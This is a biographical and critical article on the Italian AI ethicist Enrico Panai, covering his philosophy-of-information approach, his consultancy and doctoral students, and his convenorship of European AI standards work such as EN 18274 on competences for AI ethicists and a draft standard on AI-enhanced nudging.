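# Enrico Panai: from the philosophy of information to AI ethics and European standards

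## From philosophy and computing in Sassari to AI ethics

Enrico Panai is an Italian philosopher and consultant who lives in France and works as an AI ethicist, helping organisations find and work through the ethical questions their AI systems raise. He also leads the working group on foundational and societal aspects of AI in JTC 21, the joint committee in which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write AI standards. Some of those standards will support the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, by giving companies a way to show that they comply with it. Panai came to this work from a philosophy faculty, by way of software design, tourism research and cybersecurity.

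The fullest account of that path is Panai's own, in the Machine Ethics podcast interview *Running faster with Enrico Panai* (Byford and Panai, 2025). Most of the other sources are short biographical notes for events and organisations, which often share wording and do not always agree.

### Philosophy student, programmer, consultant

Panai belongs to the generation that first met computers at home. He had his first book of algorithms at ten and remembers moving easily from natural languages to formal ones. He became interested in philosophy at the end of high school, partly because of a teacher he admired. At university in the 1990s he tried to pursue both. His faculty didn't teach the computing he wanted, so he took exams in databases, networks and other subjects elsewhere in the university, and sometimes had to fight his professors to get them accepted. By his account, no other student in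 the faculty was doing this. He thought philosophers would have to deal with digital technology and could not do so from outside: "I don't like to talk about something without knowing it."

Panai's final dissertation was on the alienation of human rights in communication, and he says it already discussed AI. He had help from a mathematician, a professor and friend who was working on AI at the time. Panai says he already understood the difference between model-driven AI, in which people write the rules, and data-driven AI, which derives its behaviour from examples. He may well have learned this from the mathematician. The only evidence for the dissertation's contents is Panai's recollection decades later, and people tend to remember their student work as more prophetic than it was. The computing exams are easier to believe in, since the next stage of his career depended on them.

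Panai then worked in Italy as a consultant on information and communication technology because companies, as he put it to Byford, "weren't ready to pay an ethicist of the digital". He designed software and regards this as ethical work, though nobody paid for it as such, because choosing a code library or deciding which data to collect already has moral consequences. He also taught digital humanities as an adjunct professor in the philosophy department of the University of Sassari, in Sardinia. ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that develops independent audits of AI, says he taught for six years, as does the Italian energy company Enel in its note *Enrico Panai*. The figure in the podcast's introduction is seven. None of these sources gives dates, and the difference may only come from different ways of counting academic years.

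In 2007 Panai moved to France and continued consulting, now for large corporations. In 2017 he took a course called Strategies for Cyber Security Awareness at the Institut National des Hautes Études de la Sécurité et de la Justice (INHESJ), a French state institute at the École Militaire in Paris. Cybersecurity was also the subject of his research in Sassari.

### The doctorate

The biographical notes describe Panai's doctorate in different ways. HCAI-ep's *Invited Speakers*, a conference page from 2024, lists a "PhD in Cybergeography". The AI Standards Hub's *Enrico Panai* lists a PhD in AI ethics and cybergeography from Sassari, as does Enel's note. ForHumanity's note mentions no doctorate, only "studies in the philosophy of information", and WAICF's *Enrico Panai*, for a festival in February 2024, repeats it word for word. Little can be inferred from the omission, because the shared text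 still contains the phrase "Currently in 2017" and was probably never updated.

The author notes to *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023), by Ganapini and Panai, list Panai's degree as a PhD in cybergeography and his thesis as "Latent Cyber Battlefields in Tourism". The thesis title does not mention AI, so the degree was probably in cybergeography alone and "AI ethics" was added to the description later, although some chapters may cover AI. Panai had the doctorate by April 2023, when the framework appeared. No note gives the year of the award, and the University of Sassari's repository profile, *PANAI, ENRICO*, lists six publications and no thesis.

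The notes describe the philosophy of information as a field of study and research, but none lists it as the title of a degree. It is unlikely to have been an established part of the curriculum when Panai was a student, since the earliest work by its best-known author that he cites in his 2023 publications dates from 2001.

Cybergeography is the study of the spatial structure of digital networks and of what happens in them. Panai's work in the field appears in a 2018 supplement of the Italian geography journal *Geotema*, which Sechi Nuvole (2018) edited under the title *Antropizzazione, turismo e innovazione tecnologica*. He co-wrote three of its articles, including one on blockchain services for yachting. In another, Gavino Mariotti, Panai and Maria Veronica Camerada observe that people describe the internet in spatial terms and that much of what they do there resembles what they do in physical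 space. One can therefore look for borders in it, drawn by economic or informational influence. Hotel guests bring private and professional data with them, so protecting tourists also means protecting their data, and with it the destination's reputation. They add that weak security in tourism can affect national security. This probably explains the "latent battlefields" of the thesis, since somebody important could be attacked through a hotel network, though nobody thinks of it as a place where that could happen.

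The practical part of the article deals with security rules that are too demanding for small hotels. Italy had a national cybersecurity framework, modelled on an American one, and a simplified list of essential controls for small and medium-sized firms. Mariotti, Panai and Camerada thought that even the simplified list did not suit a small independent hotel with seasonal staff and sudden peaks of work, so they proposed a version of the framework organised around such a hotel's own processes. In support, they cite research on "security fatigue" from the American standards institute NIST. More than half of the participants brought up fatigue without being asked about it, and people worn down by security demands tended to take more risks.

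The third article, *Smart Destination e competitività in ambito turistico. Il ruolo della Cyber Security* (Mariotti, Camerada et al., 2018), which Panai also co-wrote, proposes a new classification of who owns which information in tourist accommodation. *Data Security as the Basis for the Operation of Online Travel Platforms* (Camerada, Panai et al., 2020) extends the work to platforms for nautical tourism, with trust as the central issue. This work is closer to small-scale standards work than to AI ethics in the usual sense, since it adapts a general framework to what a particular kind of firm could follow.

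### Choosing a title

Panai began calling himself an AI ethicist about six years before the interview, so around 2019. He says "informational ethicist" would be more accurate philosophically, and he had earlier used a similar title, but "AI ethicist" is easier to sell. He has since founded a consultancy, BeEthical.be, and become president of the Association of AI Ethicists.

He thinks companies started to pay ethicists because AI made it less clear who was responsible. Developers answered for ordinary software, but an AI system can to some extent act by itself, and people are unwilling to accept that something was done by a machine they cannot blame. Companies therefore needed an ethicist to work out who answers for what. This is plausible, but the timing suggests a second cause. Official bodies also published many sets of principles in 2018 and 2019, including the ethics guidelines of the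 European Commission's expert group and the AI recommendation of the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Companies that wanted to respond to these documents needed someone who could understand them.

### The philosophy of information

The title that Panai passed over refers to the philosophy of information, the theory behind his work. This branch of philosophy studies what information is and how it shapes knowledge, action and ethics. Its best-known author is Luciano Floridi, who, according to his online *Biography*, is the founding director of Yale University's Digital Ethics Center. *The CoDE Code of Data Ethics* (2023), a handbook Panai edited for organisations, gives the fullest account of how he uses the theory. It opens with a disclaimer that the ideas are largely Floridi's, that the credit belongs to the original authors, and that any misreading is Panai's own. That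 description is fair, because Panai's contribution is trying to make the theory usable inside a company.

Panai relies mainly on two of Floridi's terms, "infosphere" and "level of abstraction". The infosphere is the whole environment of information in which people and machines act. Panai takes the comparison with a natural environment seriously, and follows Floridi in making care of the infosphere the digital ethicist's main concern. A level of abstraction is the set of features someone chooses to describe a system, and this choice determines what questions they can ask about it.

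Panai explains the second term with the example of a journey. A traveller going by sailing boat needs nautical charts and tide tables, while one going by motorbike needs road maps. The purpose of the trip determines the choice of transport, which in turn determines which questions make sense. A chart of the whole Atlantic is enough for crossing the ocean, but a sailor entering a port in Brittany needs one that shows the depths and the colours of the lights. Likewise, an ethicist should settle the level first and then the degree of detail. Panai denies that this is relativism, because the purpose of the analysis determines which level is suitable.

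He chooses the informational level for data ethics, at which people, animals, plants and artefacts are all informational entities with at least minimal moral value. Many readers will object to this, since it seems to imply that an email deserves a little respect. Panai quotes a passage in which Floridi addresses this worry by saying that anyone who handles personal data should realise they are dealing with human beings and take the same care as they would in person. Companies that adopt the handbook can follow this advice without accepting the metaphysics, and most will probably do so.

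The informational level matters more for responsibility, the problem that Panai thinks created his profession. Harm from an AI system can result from many small acts by developers, data suppliers and software, each harmless on its own. For such cases Panai adopts a procedure from Floridi, which starts with the harmful result, identifies the actions that produced it and traces how they spread through the network of people and machines. Every participant is held fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless they can show that they had no part in the result. The organisation then corrects the process and repeats the exercise until the outcome satisfies its values. The legal model is strict liability, under which a dog's owner is liable for a bite even if no one proves negligence.

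This is an attractive way to get problems repaired because nobody can use the size of the team to avoid responsibility, and participants who know in advance that they will share it have a reason to be careful. It is weaker as an account of blame because it deliberately sets aside what each participant intended. It also lets the organisation decide when the result is good enough, so a company with poor values could follow every step and stop too early.

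In *The latent space of data ethics*, Panai applies the theory to organisations. Companies already make ethical choices about data, but they have not defined whose job this is, and responsibilities overlap. "Latent", the word from the thesis title, here describes decisions that people make without noticing that they are ethical.

### Thinking in paper

In the interview, Panai reduces the theory to a distinction between data, the basic records that someone collects, and information, which a person needs to make a decision. He sees AI as a means of turning data into information. Older software did this too, using logic chosen by its designers, whereas AI builds models from large amounts of data. He therefore considers AI the completion of the digital revolution rather than a separate revolution.

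A paper document carried its data and its meaning on the same sheet, and Panai thinks that people still reason as if the two were inseparable. His main example is the invoice, which he thinks should be a small set of linked records that passes from one computer to another. Instead, a company lays it out as an A4 page and prints it, and then somebody scans the page so that software can recover what was digital to begin with. Restaurant receipts are handled in a similar way. A digital till prints the slip, the customer photographs it, and an AI system reads the photograph. Universities and public offices insist on the slip, which anyone can forge, even though the trustworthy record is the one at the bank. Panai says that people put the total at the foot of a spreadsheet column because they learned addition on paper at school, but he considers the total information that belongs on a separate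 sheet.

If Panai is right, a fair amount of what companies buy as AI makes up for badly designed processes and would be unnecessary if those processes were designed better. The invoice example supports this well. His general definition, that AI turns data into information, is less convincing. It fits systems that classify pictures better than systems that produce them. Byford objected that some systems generate still more data, and Panai replied by talking about bad design, which did not really answer the objection.

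Panai also translated Floridi's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* into French, according to Enel, whose note doesn't include the publisher or year. EDES published Panai's own book, *Skip! L'arte di evitare i progetti* ("the art of avoiding projects"), in 2020. There seems to have been an earlier version, since the bibliography of the data ethics handbook lists *Skip! The Art of Avoiding Projects* as self-published through Createspace in 2018.

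### How the standards bodies fit together

Panai's later work takes place in a three-level system of standards bodies. National bodies, such as AFNOR in France, send experts to the European and international committees and vote on their drafts. SC 42, a committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC, writes international AI standards. JTC 21 writes European ones, and can adopt a text from SC 42 or draft its own where European law requires something different. Standards are voluntary, but some acquire legal effect. If the European Commission requests a standard in support of the AI Act and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but must then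 show by other means that the system complies.

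## Advising companies and building a profession

Panai took up standards work because of his clients. Most of the companies that began paying him for ethics treated it as the same thing as compliance, and he wanted to know the rules well enough to explain why a system can follow them all and still be unacceptable. He told Byford that he advises companies on their AI ethics strategy, including which tools to use and which standards to follow. He has built a consultancy and a small group of doctoral researchers around that work, and he leads a professional association.

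### Ventures and posts

The consultancy, BeEthical, works with large companies on AI and data ethics, according to HCAI-ep. Its founding date is unclear. The earliest dated trace of it is from November 2022, when Alessio Tartaro, a doctoral student at Sassari, became a researcher there, according to Tartaro's CV (2026). The firm was still active in January 2026, when *Arvin Obnasca CV* (Obnasca, 2026) listed a current post there as an analyst in AI ethics and international standardisation. A year earlier, Panai had told Byford that the company was in such demand that he wished he had more time for other things.

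The profile *Enrico Panai* from StandICT.eu, a European programme that funds experts' work on standards, lists him as an AI and data ethicist at Sardus France. The notice for a talk in India, Shiv Nadar University's *Seminar on Why Ethics is relevant for AI algorithm compliance?*, credits him with founding EthiqueNum.fr and BeEthical. Sardus France may be the company behind one or both of the other names, but no source explains how the three are related.

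Panai has been president of the Association of AI Ethicists since 2022. By his account, he and some colleagues created it because many people had started calling themselves AI ethicists. He saw some good in this, since it showed a need, but companies could no longer tell professionals from activists. StandICT.eu quotes him as saying that organisations hesitate over AI ethics because nobody has settled what an ethicist should be able to do. He has since worked on a European standard, EN 18274, that sets out those competences. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Emanuele Ratti contrasts AI ethics with clinical and research ethics, which have standard training, recognised professional roles and textbooks, and says AI ethics is at the very beginning of becoming a profession in this way. As an example of this process, Ratti cites an association abbreviated AAIE, presumably Panai's.

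His position at ForHumanity is less clear. HCAI-ep described him in 2024 as a fellow and an elected board member. The outdated note from ForHumanity lists him only as its fellow for AI and data ethics. The podcast's February 2025 introduction doesn't mention ForHumanity, so he may or may not still be on the board.

The same introduction lists him as professor of Responsible AI at emlyon, a French business school; ISEP, an engineering school in Paris; and the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan. Three months later, the University of Malta's *The Ethics and Politics of AI* (2025) listed emlyon and the Catholic University as his current posts and did not mention ISEP. The Milan post is the best documented, since Enel and the AI Standards Hub also list it. Panai says he teaches for practical reasons. He has to organize his working knowledge to explain it to students, and he can then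 reuse the result when he sells that knowledge to companies. He also says that some ethicists still need an academic job to make a living, and that the profession is not yet sustainable.

### Doctoral candidates in the firm

Much of BeEthical's research capacity seems to come from industrial PhD candidates, who work for a company while they write a thesis. Italy expanded this kind of doctorate with money from its post-pandemic recovery plan. An official University of Sassari list (2024) includes both Tartaro and Obnasca under "innovative doctorates", a scheme of three-year scholarships meant to meet companies' need for innovation and encourage them to hire researchers. The ministry assigned 5,000 of these scholarships for 2022/2023 and 13,292 for the following academic year. For each one, the university signs an agreement with a partner company. The list doesn't name the partners, but Tartaro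 started the doctorate and the job at BeEthical in the same month, which makes it fairly clear that BeEthical is Tartaro's partner company.

Panai told Byford that his candidates want a higher level of competence, not to become professors, and that he pushes them to publish, speak at conferences and meet people around the world. He said a few had left the industrial part of the PhD after "wonderful" offers from consulting firms, and he was still helping them with the academic part. Tartaro's career closely fits this account. Tartaro left BeEthical in December 2024, joined the consulting firm Accenture in February 2025 and completed the thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation* (2026), in July 2026. Panai and Massimo Dell'Utri supervised the thesis, and Tartaro thanks Panai in the acknowledgements for the opportunity and for his mentorship.

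So the training leads to jobs. At Accenture, Tartaro advises pharmaceutical, healthcare and financial clients on European digital law, including the AI Act and the data protection regulation. By Panai's own distinction, this work is closer to compliance than to ethics. One career is limited evidence, but it suggests that employers may value Panai's candidates mainly for knowing the rules.

The University of Sassari's *Arvin Obnasca* describes Obnasca's research on how to organise AI ethics consultancy, covering both the advice that consultants give to clients and the way they run their own firms. Obnasca works at such a firm, and its founder, Panai, is one of the project's two tutors. This gives Obnasca access that outsiders would struggle to get, though it would be awkward if the thesis found that the business model did not work. The other tutor, Dell'Utri, provides some distance from the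 firm.

### Diagnosis without judgement

To work out who is responsible for an AI system's results, an ethicist needs honest answers about who chose the data or who ignored a warning, and people do not give honest answers to someone they expect to condemn them. Most companies told Panai at the beginning that they were afraid to employ ethicists because they expected moralists. He prefers to compare himself to a psychologist, who aims to help the patient, does not tell others what is wrong with the patient, and can stay invisible.

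His second argument is that studying philosophy has not made his moral judgement better than anyone else's, and that once he has delivered a judgement he will defend it: "I will stop listening for everybody else." He regards this as a conflict of interest. His job is to create the conditions in which the company can reach a moral decision itself, with the right information, a sound rationale and no conflicts of interest among the people deciding.

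Panai still considers activists very important for society, but he thinks their place is outside the company. This division of labour makes sense, because a consultant who campaigned against clients would soon have none to learn from, and an activist bound by confidentiality could not do much campaigning. When there are both, activists may press a company to change and consultants may give it practical help in doing so.

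The need to listen is a good reason not to judge too early, but a weaker reason not to judge at all, because an ethicist could hear everybody out and then give an opinion. Doctors do this routinely when they recommend a treatment. Diagnosis also depends on some idea of health, so a consultant who reports that a system has an ethical problem has already made part of the judgement. Panai has his own idea of what a healthy system is, since he states a principle that every system should satisfy.

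### Running faster

That principle is that no process, AI system or ordinary software should ever steal even a second of someone's life. Panai half-jokingly calls it his religious principle and says it has guided him since he first designed software. His example of a violation is the university, where layers of software make professors fill in forms to show that they teach and do research, which takes longer than the work itself. He sees the familiar lists of requirements, such as transparency, robustness and human oversight, as proxies for an ethical system.

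This principle works very well as a test of design, because anyone can apply it and most people can already think of a form that wasted their time, but it misses a good deal as a test of ethics. A system can unfairly refuse a loan in half a second without wasting anyone's time. Some safeguards also take time on purpose, such as having a person check an automated decision or letting an applicant appeal. Panai could answer that this time is well spent and therefore not stolen, but then the principle needs a further judgement about which uses of time are worthwhile.

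His concern with wasted effort also explains why he worries about the misuse of AI, including by politicians, and about its overuse and underuse. Developers have told him of projects in which they tried AI, went back to another approach and got better results, and he would like marketers to stop putting AI where classical software works better. He also worries that people will avoid a helpful system out of fear. An ethicist with these views will sometimes tell a client to use more AI, unlike the moralist that companies were expecting.

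Panai's commercial argument follows from this. He holds that ethics keeps a company on target, although companies usually see it as a cost and the ethicist as someone who slows down innovation. He cites the Italian archery champion Marco Galiazzo, who said in an interview that an archer sometimes needs a psychologist more than a trainer, because precision comes from calm. Panai thinks the ethicist should help a company "run faster and still be ethical", and that one who slows it down may not be using ethical knowledge in the right way. He argues that a manager with a well-prepared ethicist in the room will do better work and also earn more.

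This must sometimes be true. A team that notices before launch that it has collected the wrong data avoids an expensive repair, and uncertainty about what is acceptable can hold up a project for months. The summary of Panai's Malta talk likewise presents AI ethics as a tool for reducing the uncertainty that AI brings. But he gives Byford no figures or client results, and the claim fails where ethics matters most, when the harmful option is also the profitable one. In those cases a good adviser ought to slow the company down. Dorothea Baur, another independent ethics consultant, is more guarded about selling ethics this way. According to the show notes of the podcast Pondering AI, she "reluctantly" nods to Milton Friedman, the economist who held that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits, when linking ethics to business results.

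### A dialogue over pasta

Panai's most accessible account of the job is *L'etica dell'intelligenza artificiale spiegata a mio figlio* ("AI ethics explained to my son"), which Mimesis published in 2024. There is also a French edition. The book began when Panai's son said he couldn't explain his father's work to his friends. They talked about it over a few evenings, and Panai turned their conversations into a dialogue between a father and son cooking pasta.

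Panai chose to write a dialogue partly because philosophers have mostly stopped writing them. A closer model is Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, in which a father travels with his son and thinks about quality. Panai borrows its character Phaedrus and makes him an uncle. The cooking illustrates how Panai wants ethics to work. Cacio e pepe contains little more than pasta, cheese and pepper, but Italians consider it one of the hardest pasta dishes to get right because everything depends on the balance. Panai similarly wants to give clients a few well-balanced elements and keep the complicated knowledge in the background.

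A passage from the third chapter shows what the elements might be. Roby Noris quotes it in *Etica dell'intelligenza artificiale spiegata a mio figlio*, a review for the magazine of Caritas Ticino, a Swiss Catholic charity. The son asks whether his father deals with the moral actions of a robot's arms, and the father replies that he more or less does. He works out the perimeter of the space in which the arms move, what they do there and whom their actions affect. He looks at the information that drives them and the quality of the results, aiming to make their impact negligible. Then he considers the person in charge, who must be physically present, trained to recognise danger and able to stop the production line in time, with equipment that works.

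Noris, who is not a specialist, found the style playful and thought it managed to deal with a complex question. The passage is also more concrete than most of what Panai says about his work in the interview. It describes inspection, and the father in the dialogue already has a demanding standard in mind, a negligible impact, rather than waiting for the factory to choose one.

### Putting numbers on risk

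Panai has also tried to turn this kind of inspection into a procedure. In 2024 he, Tartaro and Tartaro's colleague Zoe Cocchiaro published a tool for assessing the risks of AI systems. Their starting point was that standards bodies were already writing risk management processes, but organisations had trouble putting them into practice. The tool is meant to narrow that gap by leading an organisation through three standard risk management steps for one application in its actual setting.

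In the case of the robot arm, the company first identifies the risks, such as a worker walking into the space where the arm moves. It then analyses them, usually by asking how likely this is and how badly the worker could be hurt. In the evaluation, it compares the risk with what it is prepared to accept and decides whether it needs a fence or a better-trained supervisor. Risk depends on context, and the same arm is much less dangerous behind a locked gate. Risk also has several ethical dimensions. An arm that never touches anyone may still carry cameras that record how each employee works, which a single safety score would hide. The tool therefore covers more than one dimension, expresses the risks in numbers and displays them visually, so that the organisation can see where to act first.

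The paper is conceptual and reports no test data, so it doesn't show whether two teams would give the same system similar scores, or whether companies that use the tool cause less harm than those that don't. A buyer should want both results, because a score looks objective even when it is somebody's guess.

A comparable method by other researchers shows the limits of the numbers more clearly. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) gives the example of a system that assesses whether offenders are likely to reoffend. The assessor first works out the size of the risk from its likelihood and severity, and only then applies a balancing test, weighing the system's benefits against the possible harm. Two courts could agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about whether to use the system. This fits Panai's idea of the ethicist fairly well, as the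 tool supplies the diagnosis and the client does the balancing. The difficulty with that idea is that the client receives many of the benefits, while the risk may fall on somebody else.

### Who pays the ethicist

The comparison with a psychologist fails here because a psychologist's patient is normally the person with the problem, whereas the people with the problem at a company may be job applicants or borrowers who never meet the ethicist or hear the diagnosis. An ethicist who hopes for more work from the company has a reason to find the problems it is willing to fix. The company can also advertise that it consulted an ethicist, whatever the advice was, and confidentiality prevents the ethicist from correcting the record. This is one form of ethics washing, the use of ethics for show.

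Byford, also an AI ethics consultant, raised the structural part of this objection with Panai. Byford argued that companies want to make good products but can also use their power to enrich themselves at the expense of what society needs, for example by making it impossible for people to buy from anyone else. Byford sees different values in public bodies and research, and suspects that many of the problems AI ethics discusses would disappear if the incentives were different.

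Panai largely agreed. He replied that the industrial revolution produced new political and economic thought to deal with it, but the digital revolution has not yet done so: "We may be missing a Marx of the digital." He meant a different economic approach, not communism. His example was the employment contract, which still pays people for eight hours a day when it could reward them for working better and faster. This is an interesting answer, but it leaves the problem to future political economy, while consultants still have to bill their clients now.

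He responds more directly to the objection about ethics washing. He says a company is merely washing if it has guidelines on transparency but nobody who understands what transparency means for a particular system. He likes to quote one of his doctoral students, who adapted a line from Kant to say that ethicists without procedures are blind and procedures without ethicists are mere intellectual play. This addresses companies that have documents but no ethicist, while the objection is about companies that have both.

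Panai and his critics disagree about what causes an ethicist's conflict of interest. Panai thinks it arises when ethicists form an opinion and become attached to it, so they can avoid it by keeping their opinions to themselves. If the conflict comes from the fee, as his critics believe, keeping quiet makes it worse. The danger of a compliant adviser looks more serious than that of a stubborn one, because compliance can seem like good listening and is harder to notice.

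Psychology has safeguards against this kind of problem. In many countries, psychologists need a licence, which they can lose, and they may or must break confidentiality when somebody is in serious danger. The Association of AI Ethicists could develop equivalents, but HCAI-ep describes its purpose as promoting and protecting professional AI ethicists, not protecting the public from them. Competence requirements would help clients avoid amateurs but would do less to prevent capture, since clients can put pressure on competent advisers too.

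Panai is better placed than the objection assumes in one respect. He teaches, receives fellowships for standards work, and in early 2025 had more demand than he could comfortably meet, so he could probably afford to lose a difficult client, unlike a younger consultant with one large account. The most persuasive evidence for his approach would be a company that gave up a profitable system after listening to him. He may well have such cases, but his own confidentiality rule would prevent him from disclosing them.

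## Work in French, European and international standards bodies

Panai set out to learn how compliance works by helping to write the rules. He now works in the French standards body AFNOR, the European committee JTC 21 and the international committee SC 42. No source gives the year he started this work, and only some of his later roles are dated.

### From committee member to convenor

An undated seminar notice from Shiv Nadar University probably describes the early stage. It lists Panai as a member of AFNOR's AI committee and as co-convenor on AI-enhanced nudging at CEN-CENELEC, but does not mention him leading a whole working group. It also lists him as president of the Association of AI Ethicists, so it dates from 2022 or later.

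By October 2024 he was convenor of WG 4, JTC 21's working group on foundational and societal aspects of AI, according to an announcement from ANEC (2024), the organisation that represents consumers in European standardisation. On 21 October ANEC held an online session about what "trustworthiness" means for AI standards and how outsiders could contribute to the draft. Panai spoke alongside Pete Eisenegger, ANEC's own expert in WG 4. The announcement is the earliest dated evidence that Panai held the role, which he may have taken on some months before.

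In France, he had moved from member to officer of the AI committee by early 2025, according to the podcast introduction by Byford and Panai, though the sources don't describe the role. Panai's StandICT.eu profile also lists an AFNOR committee on AI ethics and WG 3, SC 42's working group on trustworthiness. Panai told Byford that he does the same work at ISO as in Europe, but no source mentions him holding an office at ISO, so he probably takes part as an ordinary expert.

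Working at all three levels is useful because the same text can pass through each of them. An expert who knows what SC 42 is drafting can tell a European group whether it needs to write its own version and can warn the French committee about what it will have to vote on.

### What a convenor can decide

A convenor has limited power. Under CEN's rules, the parent committee appoints convenors for up to six years and can extend the term by up to three years at a time. The committee also tells the group what each standard must cover, what it must leave out and when the draft is due, and a convenor who is unsure has to ask. National standards bodies and observer organisations, not the convenor, appoint the members, and CEN expects members to act in a personal capacity. Panai therefore can't add a subject he considers important or adopt a standard over the objections of the national bodies.

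He does control much of the process. He calls and chairs the meetings, reports to JTC 21 and judges when a draft is ready for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect public comments. He considers the technical quality of the text and the degree of consensus in the group. Consensus doesn't mean unanimity, so somebody has to decide whether a remaining objection is serious enough to hold up the draft. This is probably where a convenor has the most influence.

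For standards that support the AI Act, the convenor no longer makes even this decision alone. The European Commission sets the subjects in a formal request. In November 2025 it confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before the enquiry, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Shortly before, the Commission had reviewed the working draft of JTC 21's cybersecurity group and identified a series of improvements, so the drafters had to begin a comprehensive rewrite.

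### Paying for the work

Large companies can send employees to standards meetings, but an independent consultant gives up paid time to attend them. Fellowships from the EU-funded StandICT.eu programme have covered some of this cost for Panai. His profile lists six proposals.

The first fellowship came from a call that ran from May to July 2023. *Following the Fellows* (Muscella, Marill and colleagues, 2023) reports that the programme chose 35 of 105 applications and granted 321,000 euros in total. Panai's project, on nudging, competence and an ethics "roadmap", was the only one in the societal challenges category. The sixth came from a call that closed in April 2026. StandICT.eu's *Open Call 2* reports that the programme awarded 78 fellowships, worth 675,953 euros in total, from 143 applications.

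The programme doesn't publish what each person received, but these totals average roughly 9,000 euros per fellowship. If Panai's six fellowships were typical, he received a little over 50,000 euros in about three years, which is useful support for a consultant but much less than a salary. For the 2026 call, the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *StandICT Open Call 2* lists a similar amount, with a maximum of 10,000 euros for up to nine months of work.

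The titles of the proposals also show how his work changed. The first two concern nudging and the competence of ethicists, subjects close to his research and business. Trustworthiness, sustainability and fundamental rights appear from the third onwards, and the sixth names the framework for the AI Act. As convenor, he also oversees WG 4's projects on the environmental impact of AI, fundamental rights impact assessment, ethics training for organisations, tools for handling ethical issues, and risk management in critical digital infrastructure.

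### AI-enhanced nudging

A nudge steers people towards a choice without removing the alternatives. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges all its customers in the same way, but an AI system can learn what works on one person and adjust the nudge. A game, for instance, could learn when a child finds it hardest to stop playing and offer a reward at that moment. Panai had already co-written a framework for auditing the use of such practices on children, and in his fellowship proposals he also stresses vulnerable groups and individual free will.

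The original proposal to JTC 21, which BSI, the British standards body, published for comment as *AI-enhanced Nudging*, explains that law alone may not be enough because these nudges can work at a level of detail that is difficult to regulate. An inspector can look at one canteen, but not at a million versions of a screen that each appeared once to one user. A standard can cover the design process instead. The current draft assumes that organisations will nudge people and provides definitions, examples and guidelines, along with requirements for designing such nudges responsibly.

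The project began in Europe and then became international. DIN, the German standards body, dates the joint project from 4 December 2024. The draft is now numbered ISO/IEC 25029, and WG 4 shares it with SC 42's WG 3, the international group in which Panai also works. An international standard makes sense for this subject, since companies that personalise screens rarely do so for only one continent. The text may be weaker as a result, because countries with very different views of commercial persuasion have to agree on it.

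SC 42 approved a committee draft, with comments, by December 2025. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the next version as open for public comment in Germany from 3 July to 3 September 2026. The standard is not yet finished. Its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation, so companies that follow it will not gain a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

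The Act itself already bans AI that manipulates people into significant harm. The standard matters more for nudges that are lawful and still objectionable.

### A standard for AI ethicists

EN 18274, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists*, addresses the problem that led Panai to co-found his association, namely that clients could not tell who was qualified. DIN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* dates the start of the project to 7 June 2023. A year later the group had only begun its working draft. Tartaro, then a researcher at Panai's consultancy and an expert for the Italian standards body UNINFO, presented the project at a webinar in July 2024. According to the slides, HSBooster's *AI ethics in European standardisation* (2024), the standard would describe a competent adviser but would not discuss what is ethically good or bad, or what a business ought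 to do.

CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), the version that went to enquiry, divides the job into eleven competences. Five concern organisational governance and include training, communication, managing stakeholders and distinguishing ethical from legal concerns. The last of these recalls Panai's account of his first clients. The other six follow an AI system from design to retirement and include impact assessment, ethics-based auditing, ethical reasoning and mediation.

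Each competence combines knowledge, skills and attitudes. Knowledge is what the ethicist has learned, such as the ethical frameworks that apply to AI. Skill is the ability to use that knowledge to complete a task, and attitude is a consistent way of working that reflects the values of the profession. Ethicists demonstrate their knowledge through qualifications and experience, and their skills by carrying out managerial or technical tasks. The attitudes are only recommended. CEN intends the document as a basis for certification, but the draft sets no proficiency levels, so a certifier would have to decide what level is sufficient.

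The draft describes ethicists as "advisers rather than judges", as Panai does. The organisation's leaders make the final decisions. An internal committee must deliberate on moral questions, which the organisation must never leave to ethicists alone. However, the ethicist's listed tasks include weighing the pros and cons of competing options and setting priorities among them, which involves some judging.

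The draft also gives ethicists some protection from the clients who pay them, by requiring their contract to guarantee the independence they need. But ethicists "shall" keep the company's information strictly confidential, which in standards is a requirement, and "should" set up protection for whistle-blowers, which is a recommendation. If a company ignores a warning, the ethicist must therefore keep quiet, while protecting a colleague who speaks out is only recommended. The organisation also has complete discretion over what its ethicists work on, so it could keep them away from a troublesome product.

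Panai has a personal stake in this project. He leads the group that wrote the standard, presides over an association of the ethicists it describes and owns a firm that sells their services. Standards groups normally draw on people from the trade, since few others know enough. According to the draft, businesses, public agencies, NGOs and consumer associations also helped choose the competences. Panai's interests are still a reason to read the draft's more generous claims with care, such as the claim that hiring ethicists can bring a competitive advantage.

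The enquiry closed on 11 December 2025. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official overview from Luxembourg, listed EN 18274:2026 as published. The standard has been valid in Estonia since 17 August, according to EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026). The adopted version keeps the division into knowledge, skills and attitudes, but individual requirements may have changed after the enquiry.

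The standard has no legal link to the AI Act. The Estonian entry lists no related directive or regulation, and Tartaro's slides separate the project from those the Commission had requested. The enquiry draft lacks the annex every harmonised standard needs to match its clauses to EU law. In his latest StandICT proposal, Panai says EN 18274 creates a benchmark for a "newly recognised occupation across the EU". This is an overstatement if he means legal recognition, because nothing in the Act requires companies to hire ethicists or requires ethicists to meet the standard. The standard's influence will depend on whether clients ask for it in contracts and whether somebody sets up a credible certification based on it.

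### The trustworthiness framework

The prEN 18229 series has far more legal weight, because the Commission asked for it. The series covers five of the ten items in the Commission's request. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists these five as logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and they correspond to Articles 12 to 15 of the AI Act. A provider of a high-risk system could eventually use the series to show that the system keeps adequate records, that its users can understand and supervise it, and that it works well enough under real conditions.

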